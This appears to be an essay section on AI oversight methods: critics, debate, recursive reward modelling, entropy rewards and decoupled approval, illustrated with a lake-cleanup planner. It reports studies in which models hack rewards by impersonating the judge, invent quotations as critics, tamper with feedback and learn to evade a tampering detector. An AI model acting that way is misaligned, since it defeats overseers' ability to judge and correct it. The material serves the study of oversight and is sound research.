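This is the informed oversight problem from the discussion of approval-directed agents. Arbital's *Informed oversight* describes an overseer B who gives an agent A the reward B(y) for an action y, but who cares about U(y). Maximising B(y) amounts to maximising U(y) only if B(y) is an efficient estimate of U(y) relative to A, which roughly means that A can't predict which way the rating is wrong. As in the 2026 impossibility result, ratings can meet this condition if their mistakes are random, but not if they are predictable.

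An overseer can miss a flaw in a plan even if they are smarter than the planner. Suppose a chemist reviews a plan that names a supplier for the settling agent, and the planner knows that this supplier's product contains arsenic. The chemist understands arsenic much better than the planner does, but would have to test every supplier's product to find it. Reading the planner's reasoning would help if the chemist could follow it.

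### Rewarding variety

*Informed oversight through an entropy-maximization objective* proposes a remedy that needs no extra knowledge. If many plans get the top rating and a few of them are bad, a planner that cares only about ratings may choose a bad one every time. The proposal adds a reward for entropy, a measure of how widely the planner spreads its choices:

average rating + λ × entropy of the planner's choices.

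This is the KL penalty with a trusted policy that gives every plan the same probability, so the best policy picks equally rated plans equally often. If 100 plans are rated 9 and two of them poison the fish, a planner choosing among those 100 picks a poisonous one 2% of the time.

A commenter pointed out that bad plans may outnumber good ones. Suppose dredging is safe only if the crews clear the lake's six basins in one order. A plan that skips the most toxic basin can clear the other five in any of 120 orders. If the residents can't tell these plans from the safe one, 120 of the 121 top-rated plans are bad, and variety among the plans makes a bad choice almost certain.

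Entropy is also hard to measure. A second model could estimate how likely the planner was to choose each plan, but it can't distinguish good plans from bad ones either, so it may not detect that the planner picks only bad ones. The planner could instead output its probabilities as it writes each symbol. This works less well if the planner does hidden calculations first, because many different calculations can lead to the same plan.

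### Three kinds of help with one plan

Suppose the residents are about to give the settling agent a 9. A critic, a second AI system with access to the world model's data, points out that every reading in the table comes from surface water. The residents ask for readings from the mud and the fish, and lower their rating to 4. The critic has corrected an error caused by missing information. But the search will now favour plans with flaws that the critic misses or that sound trivial when it explains them. If the designers reward the critic for lowering ratings, it may also learn to find fault with dredging.

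In a debate, a rival planner defends dredging and offers its own forecast. The first planner predicts that the silt will seal the toxins in, while the rival predicts that worms will carry them up to the fish. They argue until they have narrowed their disagreement to something that can be looked up, such as whether carp from a similar lake contained the toxin three years after treatment. Geoffrey Irving, one of the researchers who devised debate, told Quanta Magazine that it grew out of attempts to break complex questions into easier ones. Debate makes it harder for one persuasive account to go unchallenged, and rival forecasts can expose errors. But the planners are now optimizing for arguments that the residents like, and neither has a reason to mention a problem that both plans share.

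The residents can also split the forecast into parts. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposes recursive reward modelling, in which people train agents on tasks they can judge and then use those agents to help judge a harder task. The town might train one agent to interpret fish tests and another to find comparable lakes, checking both against known cases. The agents' reports would then help the residents rate the whole forecast. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) explains a related method, iterated amplification, which combines answers to easier subquestions into a training signal for a hard one.

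Recursive reward modelling assumes that for many tasks, judging an outcome is easier than producing it. Leike and colleagues note that this can fail for yes-or-no questions, but they think asking for an explanation as well restores the advantage. Splitting a forecast into parts for helpers to judge reduces errors that arise because the whole is too big for anyone to take in, but it can miss harmful interactions between the parts. For example, a settling agent and a weedkiller might each be safe alone but poisonous together. Errors also add up. If helpers judge each of 20 parts correctly 98% of the time, independently, they get all 20 right only 67% of the time.

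| Aid | Rating error it reduces | What the search can now exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Critic | Missing information | Flaws the critic misses or can't explain convincingly |
| Debate | Trust in a single account | Persuasive style, and problems both sides share |
| Splitting the forecast | Too much detail to judge at once | Interactions between parts, and the helpers' own errors |

### Does debate help people?

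Most experiments compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for an answer that is wrong half the time. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), 68 people, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, judged factual claims with help from AI systems that had access to reference sources. Over 448 sessions of each kind, debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy lowered it slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%.

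Consultancy did the most damage when a consultant argued for the wrong answer to someone who had started with the right one. Those people kept the right answer only 49% of the time. The residents are in a similar position if they start out doubtful and hear only from the settling agent's planner.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested 507 people on little-known scientific developments. About half began with a false general belief about their topic. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy produced no gain (51.3% before and 48.8% after). Part of the debate gain could reflect confusion, since a debate that left everyone guessing would have raised accuracy to 50%. But accuracy reached 61.3% in a larger pool that added people who read a debate before discussing it in a group, so debate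 probably did more than confuse people.

Combining votes helped more. When Carro and colleagues grouped people's judgements after the debate and weighted them by confidence, the groups were right 65.3% of the time, up from 45.8% before the debate. Letting people discuss the debate didn't improve accuracy further. For the town, this suggests residents should rate the plans separately before anyone holds a meeting.

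The results are worse when people already know which answer the AI system recommends. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which 192 people answered questions on law, medicine and the constructed language Lojban with help from a model that was right 75% of the time. Half of them read the model's arguments for both answers before choosing. They were right 73% of the time and the others 69%, so both groups did worse than if they had always accepted the model's answer. The arguments produced no significant overall gain, but they helped when the model was wrong. Those cases matter most at the lake, where one bad plan can do lasting harm. The study used models from 2023, and stronger ones might produce better arguments for either side.

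Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested whether style can decide a debate. Two AI systems argued over who was guilty in a detective story, and 369 people who had not read the story chose between them. In some debates, one side used a manipulative style, such as heavy jargon or logical fallacies. This moved verdicts towards that side by an average of 8.6 percentage points, whether that side was right or wrong. The shift was slightly larger than the gain in accuracy from debate in the COVID-19 study.

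Liu and colleagues kept only manipulated debates that had already swayed at least one of six AI judges, so jargon added without this selection would probably have less effect. But training a planner to win debates would similarly select for whatever style worked.

### Weaker models as judges

People can't judge thousands of debates, so designers may use an AI judge that is weaker than the planner. Carro and colleagues tested this and found that debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4% but lowered the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72.3% to 47.5%.

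In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) asked weak judges whether a stronger model's solutions to programming problems and visual puzzles were correct. One judge could solve only 12.5% of the puzzles itself, while the model it judged could solve 62.5%. The judges' scores gave equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions. Adding a critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings and made no difference in the other two.

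In the successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was about as good as the judge, and the judge checked far less after receiving a critique. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but it seems sensible to test for both conditions before relying on a critic. Both tests take little effort where the right answers are known. A single critique gave nearly all the benefit, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference.

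### Critics under selection and training

These studies mostly had judges assess answers that nobody had selected to fool them. In 2026 Arcadia Alignment, a research group, tested what happens when best-of-n selects for whatever convinces the judge. The group sampled 50 solutions to each problem and 50 critiques of each solution, and had a weak model estimate how likely each solution was to be right.

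On programming problems, picking solutions by the judge's score alone made them more convincing but less often correct. Adding a critique prevented this, but choosing the most damaging critiques instead of ordinary ones brought no clear further gain. The experiment covered only 28 problems. In one of the experiment's three domains, formal mathematical proofs, letting the solver reply to the critique lowered accuracy.

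Training is a tougher test, because the planner can learn tricks that work on many problems. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a language model to solve mathematics problems, using a weaker model as a judge that never saw the correct answers. Without a critic, the solver's rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell. By 60% of the way through training, almost all its solutions contained text that impersonated the judge or a critic.

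In the other condition, the same model also learned to criticise its own solutions, and it received a higher reward as a critic when the judge rejected them. The judge stayed reliable for much longer, and accuracy stayed high for many more training steps. Peak accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% for training on the correct answers.

The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early trials it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, so Kenton and colleagues limited each critique to between 50 and 150 words. When they weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations from the solutions, though letting the solver reply partly made up for the weaker judge. When the judge simply compared two solutions without a critique, reward hacking appeared sooner than when it judged one at a time.

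The two experiments had conflicting results on whether a critic has to improve along with the planner. Arcadia Alignment found that ordinary critiques were enough, while in preliminary trials by Kenton and colleagues a critic that did not learn was no better than no critic. The most likely reason is that picking the best of 10 or 20 solutions puts much less pressure on the judge than a long training run does. A town that samples a few plans could probably use a fixed critic, but one that trains its planner should expect a fixed critic to stop working as the planner improves.

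Mathematics is also a favourable case, because a judge can often confirm an error once someone points it out. The residents can't confirm a claim about what the mud will be like in five years, so critics may help them less.

### Decoupled approval

Better arguments don't help if the system can alter the ratings. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) proposes a way to remove the incentive to do this. At each step the agent draws two actions independently from the same policy. It carries out one and asks the overseer to rate the other, and training adjusts only the probability of the rated action.

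Suppose a system can either write an honest report or hack the town's rating website, which adds 10 points to whatever rating comes in next. The residents would give honest reporting a 6 and hacking a 1. With ordinary feedback, reporting earns 6 and hacking earns 11, so the system learns to hack. With decoupled approval, if it currently does each half the time, the average ratings are:

| Action the residents rate | Rating if the system reports | Rating if the system hacks | Average |
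|---|---|---|---|
| Honest report | 6 | 16 | 11 |
| Hacking | 1 | 11 | 6 |

Hacking raises both averages by the same amount, so reporting keeps its 5-point lead. This holds even if the residents don't know that the website is vulnerable.

Uesato and colleagues prove this for tampering that adds the same amount to the rating of every action. They also assume that the overseer's honest approval correctly reflects long-term consequences. They tested the method in a three-dimensional apple-collecting game, similar to the one Rahtz and colleagues later used, in which the agent can alter its feedback by moving two blocks. A program trained on the true rewards provided the approval, with no deliberate penalty for tampering.

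| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Approval of the action taken (policy gradient) | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval (policy gradient) | 6% | 13.7 |
| Approval of the action taken (Q-learning) | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval (Q-learning) | 12% | 11.9 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning with secure feedback | 6% | 14.8 |

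Most of the improvement came from training on immediate approval, which removed the incentive to seek out the blocks. Agents trained this way still moved the blocks they came across on the way to an apple, but decoupling reduced this. Decoupling might also reduce MONA's remaining incentive to tamper within a single step, but overseers would have to judge actions whose effects they never see.

The proof doesn't cover actions that raise only their own ratings, such as an advertising campaign for settling agents. It also doesn't cover misleading forecasts. The settling agent's video fools residents when they watch it, regardless of what the system is doing elsewhere, so the settling agent's rating is too high under decoupled approval as well.

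### When an added check still helps

One objection to all these remedies is that each new check becomes part of what the search has to satisfy. The siren-world argument includes this objection to layered filters, and Turner advises against adding evaluators for much the same reason.

Uesato and colleagues trained a network to detect tampering. In a test on an agent it had not seen, it flagged every episode in which the agent tampered. They then trained a new agent with a penalty for setting off the detector. This agent learned to nudge the two blocks alternately, a little at a time, and tampered without ending the episode 46% of the time. Its overall tampering rate was 84%, slightly higher than without the detector.

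But a check can still help if its mistakes are unrelated to those of the ratings. In the earlier population, one plan in 1,000 was deceptive. Suppose the town adds a toxin test that catches a random 90% of the deceptive plans and passes all other plans. With 1,000 candidates, the chance of choosing a deceptive plan falls from 63% to 9.5%, and the expected true value rises from −5.5 to 1.1. With 10,000 candidates, the chance is back at 63%, so the test lets the town search about ten times as many plans for the same risk. A second test would allow another factor of ten if its mistakes were also unrelated, but would add nothing if it missed the same plans as the first.

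Critics built from the same model as the planner are likely to miss the same problems. Carro and colleagues found some evidence that using different models helps. They had panels of seven AI judges read a debate and then discuss it. When the judges were different models, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. When all seven were copies of one model, accuracy went from 50.9% to 48.1%, a change that could be due to chance.

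A check also helps if passing it honestly is easier than cheating. Kenton and colleagues told one solver to give wrong answers, but it learned during training to ignore the instruction, probably because correct solutions were the easier way to win. Honesty may not be easier in the lake example. If making the water clear costs a tenth as much as removing the toxins, a planner with a fixed budget has a lot to gain by fooling the check.

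The town can also reserve a test that isn't used in the search for a plan. It might choose a plan by the residents' ratings and then try the treatment in a tank of mud, water and fish from the lake. If nobody has used such trials to train the planner or choose between plans, the planner has had no chance to adapt to them. Uesato and colleagues suggest using a tampering detector in this way, to decide whether to deploy a finished system.

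That protection weakens if the town keeps sending failed plans back for changes. Suppose the planner keeps producing deceptive plans, each with a one-in-ten chance of passing the tank trial. After ten attempts, there is a 65% chance that at least one has passed. A failed trial should therefore make the town suspicious of the whole search. The town would do better to ask its engineers for a different kind of plan than to ask the planner for a version that passes.
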